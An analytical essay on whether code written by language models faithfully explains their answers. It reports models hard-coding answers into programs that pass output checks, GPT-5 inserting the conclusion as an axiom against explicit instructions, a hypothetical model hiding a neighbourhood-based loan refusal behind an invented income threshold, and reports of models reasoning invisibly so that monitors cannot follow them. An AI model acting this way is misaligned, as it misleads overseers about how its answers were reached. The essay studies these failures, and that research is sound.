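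Researchers had already met this difficulty in text classifiers where a selector highlights words and passes only those words to a predictor. These systems have the structure given in the equations above, with the highlighted words in place of the program. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that being the predictor's only input is not enough to require of an explanation.

Their main example is what they call a Trojan explanation, in which the highlights carry information in a form that a reader would not expect. The selector can classify the text itself, then signal the result through the position of the highlights, or by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another. It can even signal a class by not highlighting anything typical of the other classes. The highlights count as faithful because the predictor uses only the highlighted text, but a reader who studies what the words mean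 will miss the information the predictor is using.

Jacovi and Goldberg used a separate network to predict a system's decisions on film reviews from the positions of its highlights alone. The test also gave better-than-chance predictions on news articles in four categories, where chance is 25 percent. Accuracy was 41 and 42 percent for two systems that train the selector and predictor together, and 35 percent for FRESH, which trains them separately. On a dataset with three classes, however, highlight positions predicted the decisions of one jointly trained system no better than chance.

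They also predicted the decision from the highlighted text's length and its number of punctuation marks and capital letters. In all nine comparisons, this worked better than using the same features of the full text, by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. Selecting words had made these features more informative about the decision.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case with images. They applied an existing method of this kind to handwritten digits, with a selector that could reveal only one pixel of each image, and the predictor still named the digit correctly 96 percent of the time. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about a digit's shape, so the selector must have recognised the digit and conveyed it through its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to training the two networks together, which lets the predictor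 learn which of the selector's choices go with which digit.

A predictor can find such patterns even where nobody put them. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on random snippets making up a tenth of each beer review, and it reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same snippets, so they contained very little information about whether the reviewer liked the beer. Overfitting explains much of the first predictor's high accuracy, which did not carry over to new reviews. A selector trained on feedback from such a predictor may learn to supply more of these accidental patterns. In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they chose for effect, the system classified a review as positive and highlighted a full stop.

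In Jacovi and Goldberg's other main example, the dominant selector, the explanation misleads without a hidden signal. They imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with bad reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor, which receives only that word, labels the review negative. If the film had been about Hawaii, the verdict would have been positive. The predictor did rely on "disappointed" in its ordinary sense, but the explanation omits "Iran", the word that made the verdict negative.

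Jacovi and Goldberg explain what has gone wrong in these cases with a distinction from social science. Causal attribution describes the chain of events that led to a decision, while social attribution is the intention that people read into that chain. People readily infer such intentions, and in a well-known 1944 experiment they attributed feelings and motives to moving geometric shapes. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the system first summarised the text and then judged the summary, or that it decided first and then looked for evidence. A selector followed by a predictor guarantees neither process. If the selector makes a hidden decision, the real order is predict, select, predict, and the causal account of the last two steps can be accurate while the reader misunderstands the whole process.

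### What carries over to programs

A model and a Python interpreter cannot develop a private code in this way. People wrote the rules of Python before the model existed, and anyone can look them up. The interpreter does not adapt to what the model sends, so a comma will never come to mean "positive". A reader who knows Python and has the patience to work through a program can learn whatever it conveys to the interpreter. This is an advantage over highlighted words, and it removes the cause that Jethani and colleagues identified.

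Running a program does not guarantee that its names are accurate. Python would still run Ana's program if the variable `full_price` held the price of a single ticket, and a reader in a hurry might not notice. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a similar complaint about neural module networks, which assemble small neural networks into a graph for each question and then run the graph. The graph shows which modules ran and in what order, but a module may not do what its name suggests. A reader can check a name in ordinary code against its definition, but a neural module, or a function that a language model simulates, has no readable definition.

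A fixed executor also doesn't prevent the model from choosing its answer before it writes the program. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes this failure in a design close to a program and an interpreter. In one application, the network takes satellite images of a place in Uganda and produces a small formula, a list of weights for survey answers on topics such as water sources and building materials. The formula is then applied to the survey answers, using simple and public arithmetic, to predict whether the households there are poor. But if the images alone are enough to make the prediction, the network could learn to produce just two formulas, one that always gives "poor" and one that always gives "not poor", whatever the survey answers are. Either formula would produce the prediction but, much like `answer = 74`, would be useless as an explanation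 of it.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose detecting this by measuring how uncertain the prediction remains to someone who knows which formula the network wrote but has not seen the survey answers. This measure is the conditional entropy, H(*Y* | *θ*), where *Y* is the prediction and *θ* is the formula. If the system is accurate and the entropy is close to zero, the formula alone reveals the prediction and the survey answers add nothing. In Uganda, the network mostly chose between two formulas, and the remaining uncertainty was about 77 percent of its maximum for one and 72 percent for the other, so the survey answers did matter.

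The same measure doesn't help with Ana's program. Her 14 tickets and 200 pounds are already written into it and it takes no further input, so running it is enough to find the answer. Because *A* = *E*(*C*), the remaining uncertainty, H(*A* | *C*), is zero for both the full calculation and `answer = 74`. Lyu and colleagues present this property as a guarantee, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. The difference is that the formula for Uganda still had to be applied to data that was not part of it.

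*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) later showed another way to rule out hidden decisions. It proves that a selector cannot encode anything about the parts of the input it leaves out if it uncovers the input step by step and bases each choice only on what it has already uncovered. Because the proof relies on limiting what the selector can see, it would not apply to a model that reads all of Ana's question, including the numbers, before writing any code.

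The dominant selector carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve a loan and leaves the minimum income to its judgement. The model writes:

```python
income = 31000
minimum_income = 35000
answer = "approve" if income >= minimum_income else "refuse"
```

Python compares the applicant's income with the 35,000 threshold and returns a refusal. But the model might have already decided to refuse because of the applicant's neighbourhood, and chosen 35,000 to get that result. In that case, it would have written 30,000 for someone with the same income in another part of town. The program contains no secret signal and does produce the answer, but it is more misleading than `answer = "refuse"` because a reader will naturally take the income rule to be the reason.

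### What a reader can do with the program anyway

The best defence of the method is that a program can be useful however the model came to write it. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a year later, and the proof is no worse for having started as a guess. Similarly, a program that gets from Ana's tickets to 74 by correct steps is a good reason to believe that she will get 74 pounds back, even if the model had already arrived at that number before writing the program.

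Programs also make some failures easy to spot. Anyone who reads the program `answer = 74` can see that it contains no reasoning, whereas a chain of thought that the model ignored looks the same as one it used. But this helps only if someone reads the program. Amonkar and colleagues warn that a hard-coded program looks as verifiable as one that searches for its answer, and a system that checks only whether the output is right will accept both.

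A reader who is unsure can rerun the program with different numbers. If Ana buys 9 tickets, she gets no discount and should receive 92 pounds. Changing `tickets = 14` to `tickets = 9` in the full program gives 92, while the one-line program still prints 74. Rerunning is a good test of whether the program contains a method for solving the problem, but it can't show whether the model had already worked out the answer for 14.

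Running the program also makes disputes more precise. Jacovi and Goldberg list disputing a decision among the main uses of an explanation, and complain that with a dominant selector, a claim about which words mattered is impossible to verify. If the ticket office tells Ana that the discount applies only from the tenth ticket on, she can find the line that discounts the whole order and change it. Nine tickets at 12 pounds and five at 9 pounds then come to 153 pounds, which leaves 47 pounds in change. She and the ticket office may still disagree about the rule, but running the program settles what total follows from it.

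Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy for highlights fits this view of programs well. In their design, called predict-select-verify, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same decision on their own, and the system checks that they do. Users see the highlights as evidence for a decision the predictor has already made, which matches the order they are likely to assume. A developer could do the same with programs by letting the model answer by any method, having it write a program afterwards, and reporting whether the two agree. The program would then be a check on the answer, and the developer would not need to claim that it was the source.

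This defence gives up part of what Lyu and colleagues set out to provide, an account of how the answer came about. That hardly matters for Ana, because the question contains everything she needs to check the program. It does matter for the rejected applicant, because the program contains an income threshold but doesn't show where it came from. Nobody can rerun the program with another neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood isn't in it. To find out whether the neighbourhood mattered, someone would have to change the address in the original request, have the model write new programs, and see whether the threshold changes.

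## Programs that restate an answer the model has already worked out

A current reasoning model writes a trace before it writes a program for Ana's question, and it can solve the whole problem there. Suppose it works out the discounted total of 126 pounds and the 74 pounds of change. The program that follows could still compute everything from the ticket price, the number of tickets and the payment, as the PAL-style program did. It could also start from the discounted total in the trace:

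```python
money = 200
discounted_total = 126
answer = money - discounted_total
```

Or it could be the one-line program `answer = 74`.

All three programs output 74, but their outputs differ when the question changes. For the table below, a reader changes the matching value in each program, if the program contains it, and reruns the program.

| Change to the question | Right answer | Program that computes everything | Program that starts from 126 | Program that prints 74 |
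|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays with 250 pounds | 124 | 124 | 124 | 74 |
| Ana buys 9 tickets | 92 | 92 | 74 | 74 |
| The discount is 20 percent | 65.60 | 65.60 | 74 | 74 |

The program that starts from 126 can handle a different payment because the payment is one of its values, but it has no separate values for the ticket price, the number of tickets or the discount, which are already combined in the 126.

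The programs can also print different answers when the trace contains a mistake. If the model misses the discount in its reasoning, it gets a total of 168, and both of the shorter programs print 32. The full program still prints 74 if the model includes the discount in the code, but a model that has just missed the discount may well miss it again.

### Answers worked out in comments

*Once Upon an Input* tested Program of Thoughts prompting on 30 tasks, 23 of them from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A language model judged whether a program could meaningfully help answer each question, and a task counted as algorithmic if this was true of most of its questions. Seventeen tasks qualified, including word sorting, multi-step arithmetic and logic puzzles. On these tasks, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote the answer directly into more than half of its programs.

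In one example, the question is how many large things in a picture of coloured objects are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown matte ball. The program sets two counters to zero, and then the model does the counting in comments, writing that two large objects are in front of the cyan object and one is behind the brown ball. The next lines set the counters to 2 and 1, and the program outputs 3. Python skipped the comments, so it only added the two numbers.

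The right answer is 1. A reader can see from the code that adding the counters was a mistake, because the question is about objects that meet both conditions. Checking the two counts requires going back to the picture.

Gemini-2.0-Flash is not a reasoning model, so it has no separate reasoning trace, and code comments are a convenient place to work out an answer. Chen and colleagues had seen the same behavior in GPT-3. *Once Upon an Input* gives a more general reason. A programmer normally works from a specification or a set of tests, but here the program only has to return the answer. The model can meet that requirement by answering the question directly and then writing code that returns its answer.

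How often this happened depended on the task and the model. The table gives the percentage of Program of Thoughts programs that did non-trivial computation on six of the algorithmic tasks. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are OpenAI models, and o4-mini is a reasoning model.

| Task | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with errors in them | 99.4 | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| Counting objects | 98.1 | 66.2 | 93.1 |
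| Logic grid puzzles | 73.8 | 36.2 | 62.5 |
| True-or-false expressions | 65.6 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Rules of a board game | 5.0 | 81.2 | 10.6 |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The last row, CLUTRR, is the most striking because Lyu and colleagues had shown that executing a program helps on that dataset. Their rule engine combined the relations, so the model had little opportunity to write an answer such as "grandson" itself. When the models were free to choose the program, all three almost always wrote the answer into it themselves, and they were often right. o4-mini answered 80 percent of the CLUTRR questions correctly, although only about 1 percent of its programs computed anything of substance.

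### Answers worked out in the trace

Amonkar and colleagues examined the text that reasoning models write before the program. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems from each of four datasets. In Calendar Scheduling, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. In Meeting Planning, it has to plan a trip around a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, where the model uses clues to work out who lives in which house. In BlocksWorld, it has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each answer is a set of values, such as a day and a start time, that must satisfy every condition in the question.

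The models wrote some programs in Python and others in a declarative language. In Python, they had to design the search for an answer. A declarative program states only the conditions an answer must meet, and a solver or planner does the search. GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote both kinds of program for every problem, but DeepSeek used one language per dataset because the model behind its online service changed partway through the study. In total, there were 2,000 traces, each followed by a program. The prompts for Python and for Z3, the constraint solver used in three of the datasets, asked for a program that "solves it directly rather than solving it yourself in prose."

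The researchers labelled the trace, the program and the output. They call a passage in the trace solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values that belong to the answer. In one example puzzle, Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A model that decides to give each person a variable from 1 to 3 is designing a program. If it writes that Ann must be in chair 1, because Bob has Ann on his left and Cy can't sit there, it is solving the puzzle. Another label records whether the trace reaches a complete answer.

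Each program gets one of four labels, depending on how much of the trace's answer it reuses. Some programs are hard-coded. For one Meeting Planning problem, GPT-OSS worked out a schedule in its trace that involved leaving Nob Hill at 10:58, reaching the Presidio at 11:15 and meeting Robert until 1:15. Its program only prints a list of four sentences containing these times.

A partly fixed program does some computation, but it starts from decisions the model made in the trace, like the program that starts from 126. In another problem, GPT-OSS had already chosen to go straight to Pacific Heights and meet Barbara for an hour. The program adds the seven-minute journey to 9:00, adds the hour to the arrival time, and prints that itinerary without checking any others.

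A steered program does search, but the model has set it up so that the search ends at the answer in the trace. The itinerary in Qwen's trace has a departure at 9:00 and a long wait for a friend, Daniel. Qwen's program tries every departure time and every meeting time, and when several work equally well, it picks the earliest. The trace shows that Qwen chose this rule because it produces that itinerary. Ana's question has only one right answer, so a program that searches for it can't be steered in this way.

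The remaining programs are independent, meaning they search under all the conditions in the question and take nothing from the trace. One script checked whether the output matched the trace's answer, and another checked whether that answer was correct.

A script cannot recognise when a model is solving a problem in prose, and the traces were too long for people to read, with DeepSeek's averaging over 26,000 tokens. The researchers therefore used another language model, Google's Gemma 4, to label the traces and programs, and checked its labels against reference labels on small samples. A person labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and the two agreed on 103. Gemma's labels for whether a trace reached a complete answer matched the reference in 39 of 40 cases.

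The check on the program labels was weaker. Gemma's labels matched a second language model's on 19 of 20 programs and a person's on 38 of 40, but the person had seen Gemma's evidence first. Gemma had labeled only ten of those 40 programs independent, and the person agreed with all ten labels. But if one in ten "independent" programs had taken something from the trace, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time. That error rate would also make the true number of programs that inherit from the trace about twice the reported number.

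### How much solving the models did

The models usually solved the problems in prose, although the prompts in most settings told them not to. Amonkar and colleagues found solver-like passages in 85 percent of the traces, and these passages took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. In 77 percent of the traces, these passages alone contained a complete answer.

In a typical case, GPT-OSS had to find a half-hour slot on a Monday for Emily, Melissa and Frank, and Frank didn't want to meet after 9:30. The model wrote in its trace that Emily was free until 10:00 and Melissa only until 9:30, so they had to meet from 9:00 to 9:30. It then wrote a program that listed everyone's appointments, tried each starting minute in turn and printed the same slot. Gemma labelled the program independent and just over a quarter of the trace solver-like.

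Even this program depends partly on the trace. The model had not determined whether the meeting had to start or end by 9:30. Because its own solution ended at 9:30, it required the program's answer to do the same, "to be safe." The requirement made no difference here, because Melissa is busy from 9:30 and only one slot fits under either reading. On a problem where more than one slot fits, such a choice could determine the output.

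The amount of solving varied with the language. In Meeting Planning, the solver-like share averaged 38 percent of the trace when the model wrote Python, and 18 or 19 percent when it used Z3. In Python, the model must program the search through different orders of visits, which is hard, whereas Z3 does that search itself. Solving was rarest in BlocksWorld with a planner, where half the traces contained some but it made up only about 4 percent of the text. The prompts there also included a reference file describing the start and the goal, which may explain some of the difference.

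Solver-like text grew from about 3,900 tokens per trace on the smallest third of Meeting Planning problems to about 11,000 on the largest third. Handing the search to a program should save the most work on these largest problems.

Amonkar and colleagues call the solving in these traces redundant, since most programs search again from scratch and more solving was not associated with higher accuracy on the same problem. That seems a little too strong, because programs crashed 25 percent of the time when the trace contained no solving, compared with 12 percent when it did. The researchers say they cannot rule out that working through a problem helps a model write code that runs.

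Still, the results change what one can infer from a program. Unlike Codex in 2023, these newer models had usually worked out an answer before the program ran, and it was usually right. Of the complete answers the researchers could check, 2 percent were wrong for DeepSeek, 11 percent for Qwen and 13 percent for GPT-OSS. A system that reported the answer in the trace without running the program would have done fairly well.

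### What the programs took from the trace

Of the 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran and printed something. Gemma classified 163 of these, or 9 percent, as inheriting at least part of the trace's answer: 47 as hard-coded, 88 as partly fixed and 28 as steered.

GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hard-coded programs, all in Python, and 40 were for Meeting Planning. DeepSeek and Qwen wrote none on the same 100 Meeting Planning problems, also in Python, though they wrote most of the steered programs. The partly fixed programs were more spread out, and some were unavoidable because PDDL, the planning language for BlocksWorld, cannot express certain numerical conditions. The model has to work out what those conditions imply and write that into the program.

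The other 91 percent of programs searched for the answer themselves. In 1,174 cases, one of these programs came after a complete answer in the trace, and it found the same answer in 1,027 of them. This agreement alone is little evidence of whether the programs depended on the trace, because any two correct answers to a puzzle with one solution must match.

### When the trace was wrong

Cases where the trace contains a wrong answer are more informative, because a program that copies the answer will be wrong too, while a program that searches properly can still be right. The table shows how often the program was right when the trace was wrong.

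| Program | Number with a wrong answer in the trace | Number that were right anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 (32 percent) |

The hard-coded programs could not have recovered from a wrong answer in the trace, because they only print that answer. The 27 independent programs that recovered produced the right answer after the model had reached a wrong one in prose. They are the study's best evidence that running a program can determine a reasoning model's answer.

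But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. Another 20 or so were wrong in a different way. Chance is unlikely to explain 37 exact matches, given how many different wrong itineraries or block plans a model could produce. Amonkar and colleagues suggest that a program can share an error with the trace without taking any value from it, or that Gemma missed some subtler forms of inheritance.

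Both could happen with Ana's tickets. Suppose the model reads the offer as applying only to orders of more than 14 tickets. It reaches 32 in the trace, then writes a program that multiplies, compares and subtracts, with the threshold set too high, and the program also prints 32. The program calculates this result without taking any value from the trace, but the same misreading caused the error in both. Or the model might read the offer correctly, slip while working out the discount, and then change the condition in its code because the result didn't match the 32 it had already reached. The finished program would be the same in both cases.

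If a misreading caused both errors, the program shows the user where the answer went wrong. But if the model wrote the code to match an answer it already had, the threshold misleads the user in the same way as the income rule in the loan example.

A researcher could tell the two apart by replacing the answer in the trace with a different one, leaving the rest unchanged, letting the model write the program, and checking whether the output moved towards the new answer. Amonkar and colleagues did not run this test. They compared programs that happened to come after right answers with programs that came after wrong ones, and wrong answers tend to come from problems that are also harder for the program writer. The 32 percent shows that these programs don't always follow the trace, but the study doesn't establish how many of the 37 matching errors came from the trace.

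The numbers are also small. If three of the 19 hard-coded programs had been on problems where GPT-OSS happened to reason correctly, they would not be in this count. Across all problems, including those where it reasoned correctly, programs that inherited their answers were about as accurate as the rest, with a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Inheriting an answer does harm only when the answer is wrong, which was rare in these traces.

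### Why the two rates are so far apart

Hard-coded programs made up more than half of Gemini-2.0-Flash's output on algorithmic tasks but under 3 percent of the programs that ran in the study of reasoning models. Part of the gap arises because the studies use different definitions. *Once Upon an Input* counts the program that adds 2 and 1 as trivial, but Amonkar and colleagues would probably call it partly fixed, since it does compute a sum. The difference in definitions can't explain much of the gap, however, because all the kinds of inheritance Amonkar and colleagues identify add up to only 9 percent.

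Being able to reason before writing does not reliably stop a model from hard-coding answers. A reasoning model has no need to count in comments and can keep the program for computing. Yet averaged over the 17 algorithmic tasks, only about 54 percent of programs from o4-mini, a reasoning model, did non-trivial computation, compared with 46 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 59 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining programs may have had other faults, but o4-mini clearly hard-coded answers too. Models also differ a good deal within the later study, where every hard-coded program came from GPT-OSS.

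The tasks probably matter more. In scheduling or block stacking, the facts are easy to copy from the question, and the rest is a long search, which code does well. In a CLUTRR story or a question about a picture, most of the work is finding the facts, after which the answer takes only one short step. Writing a program for that step takes more effort than stating the result. But the rates differ even on logic grid puzzles, which appear in both studies. GPT-4.1-mini did non-trivial computation in only 36 percent of its programs for them, while none of the reasoning models hard-coded any ZebraLogic answers.

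The prompts also differed. In Program of Thoughts prompting, the model is told to write Python code that solves the problem. Amonkar and colleagues' prompts for Python and Z3 also told the model not to solve it in prose. With a longer warning, the number of hard-coded programs GPT-OSS wrote for Meeting Planning fell from 40 to one or none, so a few sentences of instruction can evidently change the rate a lot. Neither study changed the model, task and prompt one at a time to match the other study, so we can't tell how much each contributes. A developer who wants to know the rate for a particular product would have to measure it in that product.

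### Why a right answer doesn't reveal a hard-coded program

Developers usually score these systems by comparing the program's output with an answer key. A hard-coded program outputs whatever the model concluded in prose, so its score measures how well the model solves problems in prose. When the answer in the trace was right, all 26 hard-coded programs that Amonkar and colleagues could check were also right, as were at least 93 percent of the programs of each other kind. Developers therefore can't tell from such scores which programs searched for the answer. Wrong outputs don't identify them either, since 57 of the 84 independent programs that followed a wrong trace were also wrong.

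Running the program again with different values is a better test, but the result depends on which value one changes. GPT-OSS's program for meeting Barbara would pass if the journey time were changed to ten minutes, because the program adds the journey time to the departure time. If Barbara were free only from noon, the program would still print a meeting at 9:07, because her hours do not appear in it. A reader who tried only the first change would wrongly conclude that the program plans the meeting.

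Even a thorough reader can tell little from a steered program's code about why it was written that way. Picking the earliest of several equally good departures is a sensible default, and many programmers would write the same line for no particular reason, so Qwen's reason for writing it can be found only in the trace.

That makes the test impossible to run in full on many widely used models. Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because these return at most a summary of their reasoning. A summary might mention that the model looked at the schedules and wrote a search, but leave out the paragraphs in which it found the slot. Without those paragraphs, an outside researcher can't measure how much of the problem the model solved in its reasoning, or compare the answer it reached there with the program's output. The researcher can still look for `answer = 74` in the code, which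 is why *Once Upon an Input* could count non-trivial programs from o4-mini. But when a program does run a search, the code doesn't show whether the model had already worked out the result. The companies that develop these models could run the full test, since they have the traces.

A full trace might not be enough either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports on models that solve problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take about 6. Ana's question is far easier, so such a model could write `discounted_total = 126` right after reading it, with 126 appearing nowhere earlier in the trace.

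Six of the 163 programs that inherited an answer came from traces that Gemma labelled as containing no solving. The study's definitions rule out this combination, so these are most likely labelling mistakes. However, the same labels could also result if the model had solved the problem without writing out any of its work.

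## When the inference lies in the facts and rules written into the program

A program can copy nothing from the model's reasoning and compute its output properly, yet still leave the executor almost nothing to work out. Every program starts from a reading of the question, facts about the world, and rules that connect them, all of which the executor takes as given. If these premises already determine the answer, the model answered the question by choosing them, and the executor only draws the final conclusion.

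### Choosing a reading

Suppose the sign at the ticket office says "25 percent off from ten tickets". The programs so far would take 25 percent off Ana's whole order, which leaves her 74 pounds in change. But the sign could also mean that the discount starts with the tenth ticket. A model that reads it that way might write:

```python
ticket_price = 12
tickets = 14
money = 200
full_price_tickets = min(tickets, 9)
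reduced_tickets = tickets - full_price_tickets
cost = ticket_price * full_price_tickets + ticket_price * 0.75 * reduced_tickets
answer = money - cost
```

Under this rule, as before, Ana pays 153 pounds and gets 47 pounds back.

Neither program is hard-coded or starts from a partial answer. Both give sensible results when a reader changes the payment or the size of the discount, and both print 92 for an order of 9 tickets. The 27-pound difference comes from a decision the model made before it wrote the code, and neither program includes a reason for that decision. Comments in the format that Lyu and colleagues designed wouldn't help much, because they contain the words that support each step, and the same sign supports both programs. The rejected reading doesn't appear, so a reader who sees only one program gets no hint that there was a choice.

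Models can translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had two models translate short logic problems into formulas, three times each. One model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another, which changes what a solver can prove.

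The same thing happens in longer programs. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents, systems that write and run code over many steps, to reproduce the 72 published figures of a study on immigration and social policy. The agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the older model. The study's article and supplement left out four details, such as how to treat a value that meant "no answer" in the income data. Each run filled these gaps defensibly but differently, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000. Once the agents had the original code, they matched the published figures.

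A reading of a problem can also be wrong when no line of the program looks wrong. In a problem that Lyu and colleagues discuss, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. After five weeks, the two breakfasts would leave his weight 15 pounds apart. The model's program stores the loss and the gain as positive numbers, multiplies each by five, subtracts one from the other and prints 2.5. The variable names and the arithmetic are correct, but the program doesn't account for the two changes going in opposite directions. Of the 100 errors on grade-school problems that Lyu and colleagues examined, they put 12 in this class, and they suspected that more examples in the prompt would not fix them.

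### Recalling a fact

The question whether a pear would sink in water needs two facts and a comparison. Without its comments and declarations, the Datalog program for it reads:

```
Has_density("pear", 0.6).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("pear", density1),
            Has_density("water", density2),
            density1 > density2.
```

The interpreter compares the two densities and returns no. Lyu and colleagues wrote this program as a worked example for the prompt, so it shows what they wanted the model to produce. Its answer depends almost entirely on the number 0.6. Someone who already believed that pears float but didn't know their density could write any number below 1 and get the same result.

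The number is also doubtful. Fruit packers often unload fruit into tanks of water to avoid bruising it. Negrete explains in *Flotation Aids* that they can add salts to make the water denser, to float produce that would otherwise sink. Pear packers use such salts. A pear with a density of 0.6 would float without them, with two fifths of its volume above the surface, so at least some pears must have a density much closer to that of water, or above it. If the model had written 1.02, the same program would have returned yes, and nothing in the run would have shown which number was right.

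In another worked example, the question is whether it is plausible that Sam Darnold passed the puck. The program sets one variable to "football", because Darnold is a quarterback, and another to "hockey", because hockey players pass pucks. Python then checks whether the two words match. On the dataset this example comes from, programs and ordinary chains of thought did almost equally well, so it made little difference whether Python or the model compared the words.

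When the recalled fact is wrong, the executor carries the mistake through to the answer. One question was whether the largest city in New Mexico is also known as Yootó. Codex split the question up sensibly and correctly identified Albuquerque as the largest city, but then wrote that Albuquerque is also known as Yootó, which is a name for Santa Fe. Wrong facts like this accounted for 10 percent of the 70 general-knowledge failures that Lyu and colleagues examined.

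### Adding a rule

In another 10 percent of those failures, the model wrote correct facts but a bad rule. When asked whether solo pianists require a conductor, it wrote that a solo pianist performs alone and that a conductor leads an orchestra. It then wrote that the answer is yes only if a solo pianist is not a conductor, a rule that an interpreter will apply even though it makes no sense.

A single rule can also supply the whole inference in a proof. Kim and colleagues studied this with Lean, a language in which a person or a model writes a proof and a small, trusted program checks every step. The model translates the premises of a problem into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the conclusion into a theorem. Lean then checks that the theorem follows from the axioms. It has no access to the English text, so a model that cannot prove the theorem can add an axiom that makes the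 proof easy. Kim and colleagues call it gaming when a translation error allows a proof that an accurate translation would not, whether or not the model intended the error.

The experiments tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, on 303 problems. For each problem, the model had to classify the conclusion as true, false or uncertain given the premises. In the first set of experiments, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass. Some prompts let it choose the answer. Others specified which answer to prove but allowed it to report failure, and a harsher version of these added that a literal translation might not be enough.

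The models rarely mistranslated a problem to prove the answer they were given. They reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the answer. A second language model checked the translations in 124 cases where a model had proved a wrong answer, and judged 95 of them accurate. The harsher prompt made inaccurate translations somewhat more common, with 17 in 49 wrong proofs, compared with 12 in 75 without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that they found no systematic gaming, which seems fair for these prompts, though they warn that their checks could miss cases.

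The second set of experiments separated the two jobs. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem and left the proof blank. In the second, it received this fixed text along with the original English, and an instruction not to change the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 added axioms anyway, in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these involved faulty problems, and the second language model sorted the other 105:

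| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| A claim that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Another inaccurate change | 2 |
| A harmless addition | 2 |

An axiom that states the conclusion is the logical counterpart of `answer = 74`. Contradictory axioms have the same effect, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have used these axioms as a last resort. On 73 of the 88 problems involved, it added one in some runs but not in others. Runs with an added axiom had needed an average of 2.06 attempts at the proof, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

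DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed text. Its mistakes came earlier, in the translation. Comparing the text from the two stages made the added axioms easy to find, but it doesn't reveal a mistranslated premise, which is the same in both. The language model that judged the translations also missed some of the mistranslated premises.

Case 177 shows both failures on one problem. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. To get from one to the other, the model needs a rule that connects places with events: if a country won the most medals in the city where an event took place, it won the most medals at that event. Most readers would supply this without noticing. (As a general rule it isn't even safe, since Tokyo also hosted the games in 1964.)

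GPT-5 accurately translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event, but then could not connect them. It added the conclusion as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Although its trace included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", the model used it, proved the theorem in one step and correctly answered "true". A person who checked only whether the final proof was valid would have approved both proofs.

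Separating the jobs did not remove the problem and made the results worse. On the larger dataset, 94 percent of GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers were right when it worked in one pass, compared with 71 percent in two stages. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design was partly responsible, because the model could not go back to repair a poor translation and had to either give up or compensate elsewhere in the second stage.

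### What a contract leaves unsaid

Logic problems aim to state all their premises, but contracts rely on a good deal of shared understanding. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what happens when a solver has to work without that understanding. They took clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each one entails a given statement, contradicts it or does neither.

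They first had to relabel the data, because the original labels followed ordinary legal interpretation. Under strict logic, 71 statements originally labeled as entailed no longer were. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement tested against it is that the recipient may use the information only for the purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept that inference, but it holds only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

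Five models then translated clauses and statements into formulas. In one condition, the Z3 solver produced the verdict from the formulas, and in another, the model read the formulas and gave the verdict itself. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts and the percentage of cases in which the solver returned nothing usable even after the model had three chances to fix its code.

| Model | Model gives the verdict | Solver gives the verdict | No usable solver result |
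|---|---|---|---|
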